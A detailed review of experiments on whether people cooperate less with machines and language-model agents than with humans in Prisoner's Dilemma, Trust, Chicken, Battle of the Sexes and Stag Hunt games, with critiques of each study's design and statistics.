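| Partner's label | Cooperation with a supposed human | Cooperation with an AI |
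|---|---|---|
| Female | 62% | 55% |
| Male | 39% | 40% |
| Non-binary | 53% | 48% |
| Does not identify with a gender | 49% | 49% |

The machine penalty was significant only for partners labeled female. That was one of four comparisons, so the result could be due to chance. The large gap between female and male labels is more reliable. When people defected on male partners, it was mostly because they expected those partners to defect. They were more likely to exploit female partners.

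Bazazi and colleagues suggest that gender labels may have made the AI seem more human and so reduced the overall penalty. Testing this would require a group that played the same AI without gender labels. Each participant also saw human and AI labels one after another, which makes the comparison obvious, so some people may have treated both kinds of partner alike to be consistent.

### How well the explanations fit

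Distrust doesn't explain the results of the one-shot experiments well, since people usually expect machines to cooperate about as often as humans. It may matter more in repeated games. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues didn't ask participants what they expected, so some of the penalty they found may have come from doubt that the bot would keep cooperating.

Fear of retaliation can't explain the results of the Trust game, because players were anonymous and met only once. A second player who took all the points was safe from retaliation even when the partner was human. In a repeated game, people may defect more on a machine because they think it is less likely to punish them. This would explain why Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a penalty only in repeated games. But people who are more willing to exploit a machine would also have more chances to do so over many rounds. Because several causes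 could produce the same pattern, the researchers also studied people's emotions and beliefs. An experimenter could test for fear of retaliation by telling everyone that their partner, human or machine, will copy their last move. If the penalty disappeared, beliefs about punishment would be the likely cause.

Reduced guilt fits the Trust and Reciprocity games better. This explanation is closely related to the idea that a machine is not a real victim, since people may feel no guilt when they think nobody is hurt. The two explanations differ when the machine earns money for a person. If people care only about who loses money, a human recipient should remove the penalty, yet Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues and Dvorak and colleagues both still found a penalty. People may feel less guilty in these cases because they cannot see the person who loses money.

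Karpus and colleagues (2021) offer another possible explanation, based on theories of reciprocity. People may feel that they should reciprocate when a human cooperates, because they see that person as choosing to give up a possible gain, but not when a machine does, because they think it is only following its program and has sacrificed nothing. This would explain why people exploit a machine that they fully expect to cooperate, even if somebody else receives its earnings. None of these experiments tests the idea directly. A new experiment could let a human choose the machine's strategy before the game, at the risk of earning less themselves, and test whether people reciprocate that choice.

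The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma is the most common test, but it gives inconsistent results. The penalty was 13 points in the American experiment and 3 in the British one, and there was none in the Japanese experiment or in Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues' experiment. The penalty is clearest in repeated games and in the American Trust games, where people knew the machine had already cooperated. A single simultaneous choice may be a poor test of exploitation because many people also defect against humans, out of fear.

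### Deception about the partner's identity

Three of these experiments gave participants false information about their partners. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues needed it to compare the same kind of play under different labels. De Melo and Terada replaced every supposed human with a script so that the partner's rule would be the same under each label, and they explained this to participants afterwards. Bazazi and colleagues also used no real human partners, and a computer chose each of the partner's moves at random under every label.

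Deception gives the experimenter control, but it works only if participants believe it. If the true penalty is 10 points and 30% of participants ignore what they are told about their partner, the measured penalty will be only 7 points. Disbelief is a particular concern in the British experiment, where people met ten partners in quick succession. Bazazi and colleagues added random waits of one to five seconds to make the partners seem real, but acknowledge that some participants may still have guessed that they weren't.

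Experimenters often don't need to deceive participants. In a simultaneous one-shot game, they can pair people with a real human or a real machine and tell them which it is. In the Trust game, people learn their partner's move first, but the experimenter can limit the comparison to those whose partner cooperated. Repeated games are harder because the machine has to respond as people do. The Imitator, a program that Blonski and colleagues built from human play, comes close to doing so. People knew they were playing a program and cooperated less with it than with humans, so the penalty in repeated games doesn't depend on lying to participants.

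Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether machines should also hide their identity outside the laboratory if people cooperate better with a disguised machine and earn more as a result. They argue that only the people affected could legitimately allow this. A machine can't ask for permission at the time without giving itself away, so people would have to agree to a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras holding auditions behind a screen, but accept that deceiving people raises more serious ethical problems.

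de Melo and Terada reject concealment because people increasingly expect algorithms to be transparent, and they recommend friendly signals instead. Karpus and colleagues worry that disguise could backfire. If people can no longer tell whether a partner is human, they may start to treat humans as they treat machines. The results on secret use of language models give some reason to doubt this, since people who suspected that a model might be involved did not behave worse. But that was a single experiment, and people's behaviour might change if they regularly discovered that a partner they had taken for human was a machine.

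## Experiments with language models as partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Most of the machines in the experiments above couldn't send messages, and S#, which could, was limited to a fixed set of phrases. A language model can propose a plan in ordinary language, answer questions about it and comment on what the person did. This matters for the machine penalty because chat is one of the most reliable ways to raise cooperation between people. But the experimenter controls only the prompt and doesn't know in advance what the model will write or play.

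### Cooperative, selfish and fair agents

For *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The students knew they would meet a new partner in every round, so they could not reward or punish a partner later. Before each choice, the two players exchanged free-form messages twice, each sending one message at the same time as the other. The partner was either another student or an agent run on GPT-4.

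The agents differed only in the persona that their prompt described.

- The cooperative agent tries to help the person and maximise the joint payoff.
- The selfish agent tries to maximise its own payoff.
- The fair agent balances its own payoff against the joint payoff, with slightly more weight on its own.

No prompt instructed the agent to cooperate or defect, or to keep or break an agreement. Half of the students knew whether they were playing humans or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that they were playing one or the other. With four types of partner, there were eight groups of 144. The main results come from the students who knew.

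| Agent | How the agent played | People's cooperation, compared with human pairs (d) | People's promise-breaking, compared with human pairs (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Usually cooperated | −0.11, not significant | +0.23 |
| Cooperative | Almost always cooperated | −0.52 | +0.47 |
| Selfish | Usually defected | −0.97 | +0.72 |

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. Cohen's h compares two percentages. When both are near 50%, an h of 0.23 means a difference of about 11 percentage points. (The paper prints the d for the selfish agent without its minus sign, but its text makes clear that cooperation was lower.)

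Only the fair agent drew about as much cooperation as a human partner. With 144 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from roughly −0.34 to 0.12, so people may cooperate slightly less with it than with a human. People more often agreed to cooperate with the fair agent than with each other, but they also broke those agreements more often, which the overall cooperation rate does not show.

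It is also unclear whether the fair agent removed the machine penalty or made up for it by being a good partner. Wang and colleagues compared openly human partners with openly artificial ones, so their results combine the effects of what people believed about their partner and how the partner played. Students rated the fair agent as much more trustworthy (d = 1.16) and more cooperative (d = 1.22) than students in human pairs rated each other. If people cooperated no more with this agent than with a human rated less trustworthy, they may still be somewhat reluctant to cooperate with machines.

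The students who didn't know whether they were playing a person or a machine showed the same main pattern across the three personas, so the "machine" label can't be the only reason for the low cooperation with the cooperative and selfish agents. The selfish agent usually defected, which fairly clearly explains the low cooperation with it. People's defection against the cooperative agent looks more like the exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found. In a game with no future rounds, a player risks nothing by exploiting a partner that always cooperates.

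### Beliefs about what other people do

After the game, students estimated how often other participants in their group had cooperated, and earned 10 yuan for a correct answer. Wang and colleagues call these beliefs about what most people do descriptive norms. Students who had played the fair agent gave the highest estimates, well above those in human pairs (d = 0.65), even though people had not cooperated more. Students who had played the cooperative agent were divided over whether others would exploit it or reciprocate.

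These estimates were more strongly related to a student's own cooperation than anything else in the questionnaire. Wang and colleagues conclude that the fair agent established cooperation as a norm. However, students who played only agents never saw another student make a choice. They may have assumed that other students behaved as they did, in which case their own cooperation produced the belief. Students in human pairs had seen other people break their promises, which might explain why their estimates were lower.

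### Do occasional broken promises help?

The paper's most surprising claim is that an agent does better if it sometimes breaks its word. The cooperative agents consistently kept their agreements. If they broke none, the reported effect sizes imply that the fair agents broke about 10% of theirs and the selfish agents about 70%. Wang and colleagues fitted a curve in which each person's cooperation rises and then falls as the agents they met break promises more often. They describe occasional breaches as "associated with increased human cooperation".

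The rise in cooperation is small. Based on the coefficients, cooperation peaks when agents break about 18% of their promises. If the model predicts the log-odds of cooperating, as the size of the coefficients suggests, cooperation at the peak is at most 6 percentage points higher than with agents that keep every promise.

A more serious problem is that the curve pools the three personas, which differ in much more than promise-breaking. The cooperative agents are at the left end, the fair agents slightly to the right and the selfish agents far to the right. People cooperated most with the fair agents, so the curve would have a hump even if those agents succeeded for a reason other than promise-breaking, such as their messages or the way they proposed agreements. Human coders who read the fair agents' reasoning found that the agents broke agreements mainly to avoid risk or inequality. People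 may respond well to a partner that protects itself from exploitation without liking its broken promises.

An experimenter could test the claim by using one persona throughout and having a computer change a random 0%, 10% or 20% of the agent's cooperative choices to defections after an agreement. If people cooperated more at 10% than at zero, broken promises would be the cause. The existing experiment can't show this, and Rahwan, Hu and their coauthors acknowledge in the published paper that their findings are correlational. In the preprint, they explained the fair agent's success by strong reciprocity, a willingness to cooperate combined with a readiness to stop when others don't. In the published version, they present this explanation as a hypothesis.

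The findings about the agents may generalise better than those about people. In simulations without people, fair agents run on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also broke some agreements. But the human participants, most of them Chinese university students, played only against GPT-4, which is now an old model.

### Chat with GPT-5.2 in repeated games

Anwar and Georgalos studied chat in repeated games. The October 2026 version of their paper covers 234 participants in four treatments. In three treatments, participants played with GPT-5.2 and had no chat, one chat before each supergame, or a chat before every round. In the fourth, participants played with each other and chatted before every round. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

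| Partner and chat | All rounds | First round of each supergame | Later rounds | Last three supergames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 58% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2, before each supergame | 84% | 92% | 82% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, before every round | 85% | 89% | 83% | 83% |
| Human, before every round | 76% | 83% | 74% | 80% |

One conversation raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added less than one point. GPT-5.2 played much the same way with and without chat, opening with cooperation in essentially every supergame. The increase therefore came from the people, who presumably learned something from the conversation that they hadn't learned from playing.

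Participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 may have learned how it would respond to defection. In 98% of the conversations before a supergame, it stated an identifiable rule for its later moves, most often tit-for-tat. With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile for a person who sees at least about a 27% chance that their partner is a conditional cooperator, so even a statement they only partly believed could be enough to persuade them to cooperate. Participants without chat could see that GPT-5.2 started by cooperating, but they had to risk defecting to find out whether it would retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos didn't ask participants what they expected, so this explanation remains untested.

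They suggest a related reason why more chat didn't help. When two people play, talking during a supergame gives them a chance to repair cooperation after a defection. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so there was less need for this.

People cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person when both treatments allowed chat before every round (95% confidence interval about 0 to 17, p = 0.051). In the last three supergames, the difference was only 3 points (95% confidence interval roughly −7 to 13). These results make a large machine penalty unlikely in this setting, but they don't rule out a modest one once people have some experience.

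The treatments also differed in chat time and university. People had 120 seconds for each chat with GPT-5.2 before a round but 40 seconds with another person. The two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2 were at Lancaster and the other two were at Birmingham, so the effect of chat and the effect of the partner both depend on comparing students at different universities. A difference between universities is unlikely to account for all of the 35-point effect, but it could easily account for 8 points. The comparison between one chat and a chat before every round does not have this problem because both groups were at Lancaster.

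### Who defects first, and which strategies people use

GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so cooperation usually broke down because the person defected. This happened often in the treatment without chat, and Anwar and Georgalos interpret it as exploitation of a benevolent machine. Some participants may also have defected because they expected GPT-5.2 to defect, at least before they had seen it play.

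When pairs chatted before every round, the most common estimated strategy was tit-for-tat among people paired with a human and unconditional cooperation among people paired with GPT-5.2. The March 2026 version of the paper gives detailed estimates for what appear to be the same two groups that chatted with GPT-5.2. "Two-round punishment" means cooperating until the partner defects, then defecting for two rounds.

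| Estimated strategy | One chat, all supergames | One chat, last three | Chat every round, all supergames | Chat every round, last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 14% | 21% | 40% | 12% |
| Tit-for-tat | 8% | 12% | 0% | 21% |
| Grim trigger | 56% | 49% | 12% | 22% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 12% | 7% | 21% | 21% |
| Two-round punishment | 8% | 4% | 21% | 21% |
| Always defect | 2% | 8% | 6% | 3% |

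Leaving out the first four supergames cuts the share of unconditional cooperators in the every-round group from 40% to 12%. Four other strategies have nearly equal shares of 21% or 22%, which suggests that there were too few defections to tell the strategies apart, although people may have changed how they played.

The estimates for GPT-5.2 have the same weakness. In the group with one chat, grim trigger accounted for 43% of its play over all supergames but 10% over the last three. Since the model started afresh in every supergame, the change must have come from people's messages or play, or from chance. It is therefore risky to infer from these estimates that people trust an AI unconditionally or are especially quick to punish it.

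### Promises and threats

Anwar and Georgalos classified what each player wrote in each chat. The table gives the percentage of chats in which a player used each kind of statement.

| Statement | GPT-5.2, one chat | People with GPT-5.2, one chat | GPT-5.2, chat every round | People with GPT-5.2, chat every round | People with people, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise to cooperate | 98% | 39% | 99% | 27% | 45% |
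| Promise to cooperate if the partner does | 86% | 5% | 60% | 1% | 0% |
| Threat to punish defection | 96% | 11% | 64% | 2% | 0% |
| Question about the partner's strategy | 5% | 34% | 2% | 30% | 17% |
| Social or emotional remark | 9% | 18% | 7% | 19% | 9% |

GPT-5.2 made most of the promises and nearly all of the threats, while people often asked it what it would do. Almost every chat before a supergame contained both a promise and a threat from GPT-5.2, so the experiment can't show which of them increased cooperation, or whether a friendly conversation with neither would have worked as well.

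Anwar and Georgalos conclude that participants almost always keep promises to cooperate but carry out threats only about half the time. They add that people feel bound by a promise even when they make it to a machine. When the partner had cooperated or the supergame was just starting, players who had made a conditional promise cooperated 94% of the time with one chat and 98% with a chat before every round. In the every-round treatment, players who had made a threat defected in half of the 108 cases in which their partner had just defected.

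These figures mostly describe GPT-5.2, because in the every-round treatment it made about 544 of the 558 threats and nearly all of the conditional promises. They show that GPT-5.2 usually kept its promises, which may be why people cooperated with it, but they provide very little evidence about whether people keep promises to an AI.

The 50% figure for threats may also understate GPT-5.2's consistency. Suppose a person defects, and GPT-5.2 then proposes a fresh start and threatens to defect in the following round if the person defects again. Cooperating now is consistent with that threat, but the measure counts the threat as not carried out because GPT-5.2 didn't defect in response to the person's last defection.

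A small set of unconditional promises provides better evidence about people. Before a supergame, players made 37 statements that they would always cooperate, about 34 of which came from people. All 37 players cooperated in the first round. Anwar and Georgalos could follow 33 of the statements through a whole supergame, and the player cooperated throughout in 25 of them. So people seem to have kept about three-quarters of these promises to the end. People who already intend to cooperate are probably more willing to say so, which means this doesn't show that promising made them cooperate.

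People rarely stated a rule when they could chat before every round. They stated one in 26 chats with GPT-5.2 and followed it in their next choice after 22 of them. In human pairs, people cooperated after 85% of chats in which they had promised to cooperate and 78% of chats in which they had not, but the difference was not significant.

### How a new human baseline changed the conclusion

The March 2026 version of the paper reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It covered only the two treatments with chat, which had 126 participants. Anwar and Georgalos took their human baseline from an experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) with 108 people. In the last three supergames of that experiment, people who chatted before every round cooperated with each other 99% of the time, and those who chatted only before each supergame did so 94% of the time. Cooperation with GPT-5.2 stayed at about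 82%. The March version concluded that people cooperate with AI but "don't trust it the way they trust other humans".

For the October version, the researchers ran their own sessions with human pairs, who cooperated only 80% of the time in the last three supergames. With chat before every round, people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 was now 3 points above the human baseline, instead of about 16 points below it. People cooperated with GPT-5.2 at nearly the same rate in both versions, so the different conclusion came from the new baseline.

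The two human experiments used the same payoff table and a continuation probability of 80%, but in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, each player saw a signal of the partner's choice that was correct 90% of the time, and the player's payoff depended on that signal. When both players cooperated, each therefore had an expected payoff of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27 points instead of 30. The other expected payoffs are calculated the same way.

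| | GPT-5.2 experiment | Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| R, S, T, P | 30, 0, 37, 17 | 27, 3, 35, 19 |
| Greed (T − R) | 7 | 8 |
| Fear (P − S) | 17 | 16 |
| Gain from mutual cooperation (R − P) | 13 | 8 |
| Chance of grim trigger that makes cooperation worthwhile | 0.27 | 0.40 |

The March version described the baseline as having no noise. It also mistakenly used 30 instead of 17 for the loss from being exploited, which gave a threshold of 0.40 for its own game and hid one sign that the games were different.

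With chat before every round, Dvorak and Fehrler's participants cooperated at a rate of 90% over all rounds, compared with 76% for the new human pairs. Noise doesn't explain the higher rate in this borrowed baseline, because it makes cooperation less attractive and should have lowered the rate. Chat length doesn't explain it either, since both groups had 40 seconds. The gap may reflect differences between the participants or in how the experimenters ran the sessions.

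This 13-point gap between two groups of people is larger than the 8-point difference between human and AI partners in the October version. A researcher who compares an AI partner with human pairs from another study could therefore find a penalty, a benefit or no effect, depending on which study the pairs come from. The October version avoids noise, but its human pairs still come from a different university than the participants who chatted with GPT-5.2. The safest design would randomly assign people at the same laboratory to a human or an AI partner and give everyone the same time to chat.

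The two versions also differ on the conversations. The March version reported fewer emotional and social messages with the AI than with other people, and suggested that this might help explain the lack of trust. In the October data, people made such remarks in 19% of their chats with GPT-5.2 before a round and 9% of their chats with other people. The researchers had changed both the human comparison group and the method of classifying messages. People also had three times as long to chat with GPT-5.2, so the higher figure doesn't show that they were friendlier towards it.

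### Reconciling the results with the machine penalty

In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people who couldn't chat with their opponent cooperated less with a language model than with a supposed human. The 30 participants each played 50 rounds against each of three supposed opponents: a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. The opponent was always GPT-4 Turbo, prompted to maximise its own score. People cooperated 54.0% of the time with the supposed human, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based AI and 47.7% when they knew they were playing a language model. Both gaps of about 6 points between the human and AI conditions are statistically significant.

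The same model played under every label, so this design comes close to isolating the effect of what people believed about their opponent. As with S++, though, the model's reactions to people's play may have widened the gap. The experiment was also small. The paper describes the order of the games as random but also refers to the supposed human opponent as the "third trial". If people always played the supposed human last, practice or fatigue could explain some of the gap.

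The penalty of about 6 points is broadly in line with the 10 points that Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found for S++, also in long games without chat. The more favourable results come from experiments that allowed conversation. Anwar and Georgalos report that Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov (2025) also found that communication increases cooperation with language models in one-shot games.

All three agents that Wang and colleagues tested could hold a conversation and reach agreements, but people cooperated much less with two of them than with a human partner. The agents' personas accounted for the difference, probably because a persona affected what the agent did after the conversation as well as what it wrote.

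Repetition may explain why a dependable partner did well in one experiment and badly in the other. GPT-5.2 usually cooperated and kept its promises, much like the cooperative agent in the Chinese experiment. That agent met each student only once, so a student could break an agreement and keep the extra points. GPT-5.2 would probably meet the same person again and had usually announced that it would retaliate, so a person would earn less by always defecting than by cooperating. This gives even people who feel little guilt about exploiting a machine a reason to cooperate.

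This explanation rests on a comparison of two experiments that also differ in model, country and prompt. A direct test would use the same agent in one-shot and repeated games, with and without an announced plan to retaliate. If the explanation is right, the announcement should have a much larger effect in the repeated games.

Anwar and Georgalos go further and write that the machine penalty disappears with communication. But their experiment had no human pairs playing without chat, so it can't show that there was a penalty in the first place. The only human figure they offer for games without chat is Dvorak and Fehrler's 26% cooperation rate, which comes from the noisy game and is far below the 49% with GPT-5.2.

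## Experiments on coordination: Stag Hunt, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes

To test whether a person and a machine can settle on a joint arrangement, researchers need games other than the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who defects may always be trying to exploit the partner. In a coordination game, two players can miss every stable outcome simply because their expectations didn't match. Besides the Stag Hunt and Chicken, researchers often use Battle of the Sexes, which doesn't satisfy the four inequalities that define a social dilemma.

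### Battle of the Sexes and taking turns

A couple want to spend the evening together. One prefers football and the other prefers ballet, but each would rather go to the other's favourite than go alone. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, used these payoffs, with the football fan's points first:

| | Ballet fan picks football | Ballet fan picks ballet |
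|---|---|---|
| **Football fan picks football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Football fan picks ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. The words "cooperate" and "defect" fit this game badly. If cooperating means picking the partner's favourite, two cooperators end up in different places and get nothing. The payoffs are then R = 0, P = 0, T = 10 and S = 7, and the first three of the four inequalities fail.

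If the players take turns, each gets 10 in one round and 7 in the next, an average of 8.5. The table compares this with other ways of playing ten rounds.

| How the pair plays | Football fan's points | Ballet fan's points | Rounds in which they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| Both always pick football | 100 | 70 | 10 |
| The football fan always picks football and the ballet fan alternates | 50 | 35 | 5 |
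| Each picks their own favourite with probability 10/17 | 41 | 41 | 4.8 |
| Each always picks their own favourite | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth row shows the average payoffs in the equilibrium where both players choose at random. Taking turns gives each player about twice as much. It is also stable, because a player who departs from the pattern gets 0 in that round instead of 7 or 10. This is true even in a round that both players know is the last, when a selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma would defect. Starting is the hard part, because players who can't talk have to recognise the pattern and work out who goes first. Akata and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which people often ended up taking turns.

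### GPT-4 against simple programs

Akata and colleagues tested GPT-4 and four other language models in ten-round games from six families. Each model received the rules and the history of play as text and answered with a single letter. The researchers divided each model's score by the highest score it could have earned if both players had acted for its benefit. GPT-4 averaged 0.87 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 0.80 in the family that includes Battle of the Sexes.

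Those averages are weak evidence of poor coordination, because perfect turn-taking in the game above would score only 0.85. The games in which GPT-4 played against simple programs are more informative.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 10, R = 8, P = 5, S = 0), GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated. Another program defected only in the first round. GPT-4 cooperated in that round and then defected in the other nine, much as grim trigger would. It earned 90 points this way and would have earned 72 if it had kept cooperating. The program earned 10 points instead of 82, so the pair's combined score was 100 instead of 154.

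The result held when the researchers changed the wording, the labels and the order of the options. When they told GPT-4 in advance that the program would defect only once, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began cooperating again (from the third round, according to the 2023 preprint). GPT-4 didn't change its play in the last round or when the chance of another round varied, so it doesn't seem to have been working out the equilibrium.

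In Battle of the Sexes, Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favourite. GPT-4 picked its own favourite every time, so the two chose the same option in only five of the ten rounds. This inflexibility lowered both players' scores. GPT-4 earned 50 points, when following the pattern would have earned it 85.

Always picking one's favourite option in this game earns 10 points when the partner gives way and nothing otherwise, so it beats the average of 8.5 from taking turns if the partner gives way more than 85% of the time. The alternating program gave way only half the time, whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4 was somewhat flexible with a program that always picked GPT-4's less preferred option, switching to that option in six of the ten rounds.

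GPT-4 could predict the program's alternating pattern even though it failed to follow it. When asked to predict the program's next move while playing, it was correct from the fifth round, and when it only read about a game between two other players, it was correct from the third. Akata and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then alternated from the fifth round and matched the program in eight of ten rounds, scoring 71 points to the program's 65.

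### GPT-4 against people

Akata and colleagues recruited 195 people online to test whether the prediction prompt also helps GPT-4 with human partners. Everyone played ten rounds of each game, in random order, for £3 plus up to £2 depending on their points. The instructions described the partner as either a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. Some participants played with ordinary GPT-4 in both games, and the others played with GPT-4 using the prediction prompt.

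The table gives the effect of the prompt. The score coefficients seem to be in points per round. The others seem to be changes in log-odds, and the last column gives the largest change in percentage points that each could represent.

| Outcome | Coefficient (95% confidence interval) | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Person's score, Battle of the Sexes | 0.74 (0.32 to 1.15) | 0.74 points a round |
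| Both pick the same option, Battle of the Sexes | 0.33 (0.15 to 0.51) | Up to 8 percentage points |
| Person's score, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.10 (−0.31 to 0.51) | Not significant |
| Both cooperate, Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.24 (0.05 to 0.42) | Up to 6 percentage points |
| Person guesses that the partner was human | 0.54 | Up to 13 percentage points |

The two results for Battle of the Sexes are consistent. Matching in 8% more of the rounds, at an average of 8.5 points per match, would add about 0.7 points per round.

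The prompt helped much less with people than with the alternating program, where it raised matching by 30 percentage points. People can adapt, which may explain the difference. Someone who notices that GPT-4 always picks its favourite can give in and take 7 points a round. The pair then matches every time, but the matching rate doesn't show that only one player is conceding.

The result for guesses is less certain than reported. Participants made 390 guesses, two each, but the reported precision would require nearly 4,000 independent guesses. The analysis may have counted each guess once per round. With 390 guesses, the test statistic would fall from 8.3 to about 2.6, though the effect would probably still be significant. The analysis of matching also seems to treat rounds played by the same person as independent, which would exaggerate its precision.

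Akata and colleagues did not test pairs of people, so their experiment can't show whether GPT-4 coordinates worse than a person would. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review of 15 comparisons between language models and people, still lists the experiment as finding that language models did worse than humans.

The experiment also had no chat. Chat might help, since one message could settle who goes first, but the evidence from pairs of language models is mixed. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), results in Battle of the Sexes varied widely by model and language. Llama 4 Maverick's coordination improved slightly over the course of the game without messages and declined slightly with them. The experiment used fewer runs for this game, so these small changes may be due to chance.

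### Chicken with a supposed human or computer

In *A Computer-Based Method for the Investigation of Human Behavior* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), Korean university students played 150 rounds of Chicken. Two cars drove towards each other on a screen for three seconds, and the student could press a key to avoid a crash. If both players kept going, each lost 1,000 points. If only one gave way, that player lost 300 points and the other gained 300. If both gave way, neither gained or lost points.

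With these payoffs, a player who cares only about points should keep going if the other player is more than 70% likely to avoid. Taking turns averages zero points a round, the same as both avoiding every time, so this version of Chicken narrowly fails the third inequality.

The experimenters told one group that they were playing a person in the next room and the other that they were playing a computer. Both groups played the same program, which chose its moves partly by comparing how kind each player had recently been. The experimenters set it to favour taking turns for the first 50 rounds. It mostly kept going for the next 50, then returned to its original settings for the last 50.

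Kim and colleagues looked at every run of three consecutive rounds and counted how many showed turn-taking. The average was 4.79 per 50-round phase for students who believed they were playing a person and 2.37 for those who knew they were playing a computer (p = 0.03). The researchers conclude that people are more sensitive to fairness with a human opponent.

This is weak evidence. Only 18 students remained in the analysis, and the text and the table of scores are inconsistent about which group had eight and which had ten. The statistical test also treated each student's three phases as if they came from different people. Turn-taking was rare in both groups, occurring less often than the 7.5 cases per phase in the researchers' simulation of two players choosing at random. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly.

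Both groups did badly, finishing about 80,000 points below where they had started. They lost about 32,500 points each in the phase when the program mostly kept going, although a student who avoided every time would have lost at most 15,000. Some students may have accepted crashes to punish the program or to force it to give way. Others may have been slow to respond, because doing nothing counted as keeping going. The round ended as soon as one player avoided, so a student could wait to see whether the program would give way, which isn't possible when both players choose at the same time.

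Karpus and colleagues' one-shot Chicken game is better evidence for the effect of the label alone. People cooperated less with an AI than with a human, even though they expected the AI to cooperate.

### Pig Chase, a Stag Hunt on a grid

In Pig Chase, a person and an AI agent move around a small grid and try to trap a pig between them. *Examining the Effects of Race on Human-AI Cooperation* (Atkins, Brown and Dancy, 2021) used the game as a Stag Hunt. Catching the pig takes both players and earns the person 25 points, but the person can instead leave alone through an exit for 5 points. Each move deducts a point.

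A failed hunt can lose a player many points because each move deducts one. In the later experiment described below, a trial ended after 25 actions, so a person who used them all without catching the pig lost 25 points. Suppose that a successful hunt takes ten moves and leaving takes four. Hunting then yields 15 points if it succeeds and −25 if it fails, while leaving yields 1, so hunting has the higher expected score only if its chance of success is above 65%.

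Atkins and colleagues tested whether people cooperate differently with an AI depending on whose behaviour they are told it learned from. They told some of their 186 American participants that the AI had trained on a mostly Black population and others that it had trained on a mostly White one. A control group heard nothing about race. The agent had not actually learned from anyone's behaviour and used A*, a standard method for finding the shortest path, to catch the pig. The table shows average final scores.

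| Participants | AI described as trained on Black people | AI described as trained on White people | Race not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 22.6 | 12.3 | 8.9 |
| White | 24.1 | 39.1 | 62.6 |

Neither the AI's supposed training population (p = 0.64) nor its interaction with the participant's own race (p = 0.17) had a significant effect. The paper's abstract nevertheless emphasises that Black participants scored highest with the "Black" AI, and White participants with the "White" AI and in the control group.

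In *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, Dulam and Dancy (2025) repeated the experiment and analyzed data from 935 people. They added a group of participants who identified as Asian, mixed or other, and showed some participants a photograph of a Black or White person. The AI's presented race again had no significant effect overall (p = 0.12), but this time its effect depended on the participant's race (p < 0.01). The earlier pattern didn't clearly return. Black participants had previously done best when the AI was presented as Black, but here they had low scores in two of the three conditions that presented it that way.

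These scores probably do not measure willingness to cooperate. People caught the pig in about 67% of trials, ran out of actions in 21% and left through an exit in only 12%. To check that participants were paying attention, the experimenters had told everyone to leave in the eighth trial. The first three trials were practice, so this instruction alone would produce exits in one of the twelve remaining trials, or about 8%. If the analysis included that trial, people chose to leave in only about 4% of trials. Most differences in score would then come from how efficiently people trapped the pig. That depends on skill, such as noticing that the agent moved only when the person did, and Dulam and Dancy suggest that many participants never noticed this.

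Neither experiment included a supposed human partner, so they can't measure a machine penalty. The agent also went after the pig every time. Participants could learn this within a few trials, and then had little reason to fear that it would abandon the hunt.

### Few Stag Hunts pair people with machines

Stag Hunts in which a person plays a machine seem to be rare, apart from Pig Chase and the one-shot game that Karpus and colleagues ran. Several papers whose titles or methods look relevant test something else.

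Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, compared language models with 30 people who had chosen between stag and hare in 15 pictures of a grid. Each picture was a separate choice, so the people did not play through a hunt. Their choices barely agreed with those of expert judges (a kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with the experts was 0.60. A model that chooses as experts do may therefore predict an ordinary partner's choices poorly.

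In *Theory of Minds* (2019), people watched three hunters on a grid and judged who was working with whom, but did not play themselves. The "human" in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) appears to be a learning algorithm with human-like attitudes to loss.

This is a serious gap because the Stag Hunt is the game best suited to testing whether people trust a machine to cooperate. Karpus and colleagues used only one set of payoffs. Repeating their game with different values of T would give a better estimate of how much people trust machines compared with humans.

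### What cooperation rates miss

The usual measures for the Prisoner's Dilemma can rank pairs wrongly in a coordination game. Under the payoffs from the Korean Chicken experiment, two players who take turns avoiding would each lose nothing on average. Two players who both avoid in half the rounds and crash in the rest would each lose an average of 500 points per round. Individual cooperation rates are 50% in both pairs, but the mutual cooperation rate is zero for the pair that takes turns and 50% for the pair that crashes.

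Experimenters therefore need to record how often a pair reaches a stable outcome, as well as each player's score.

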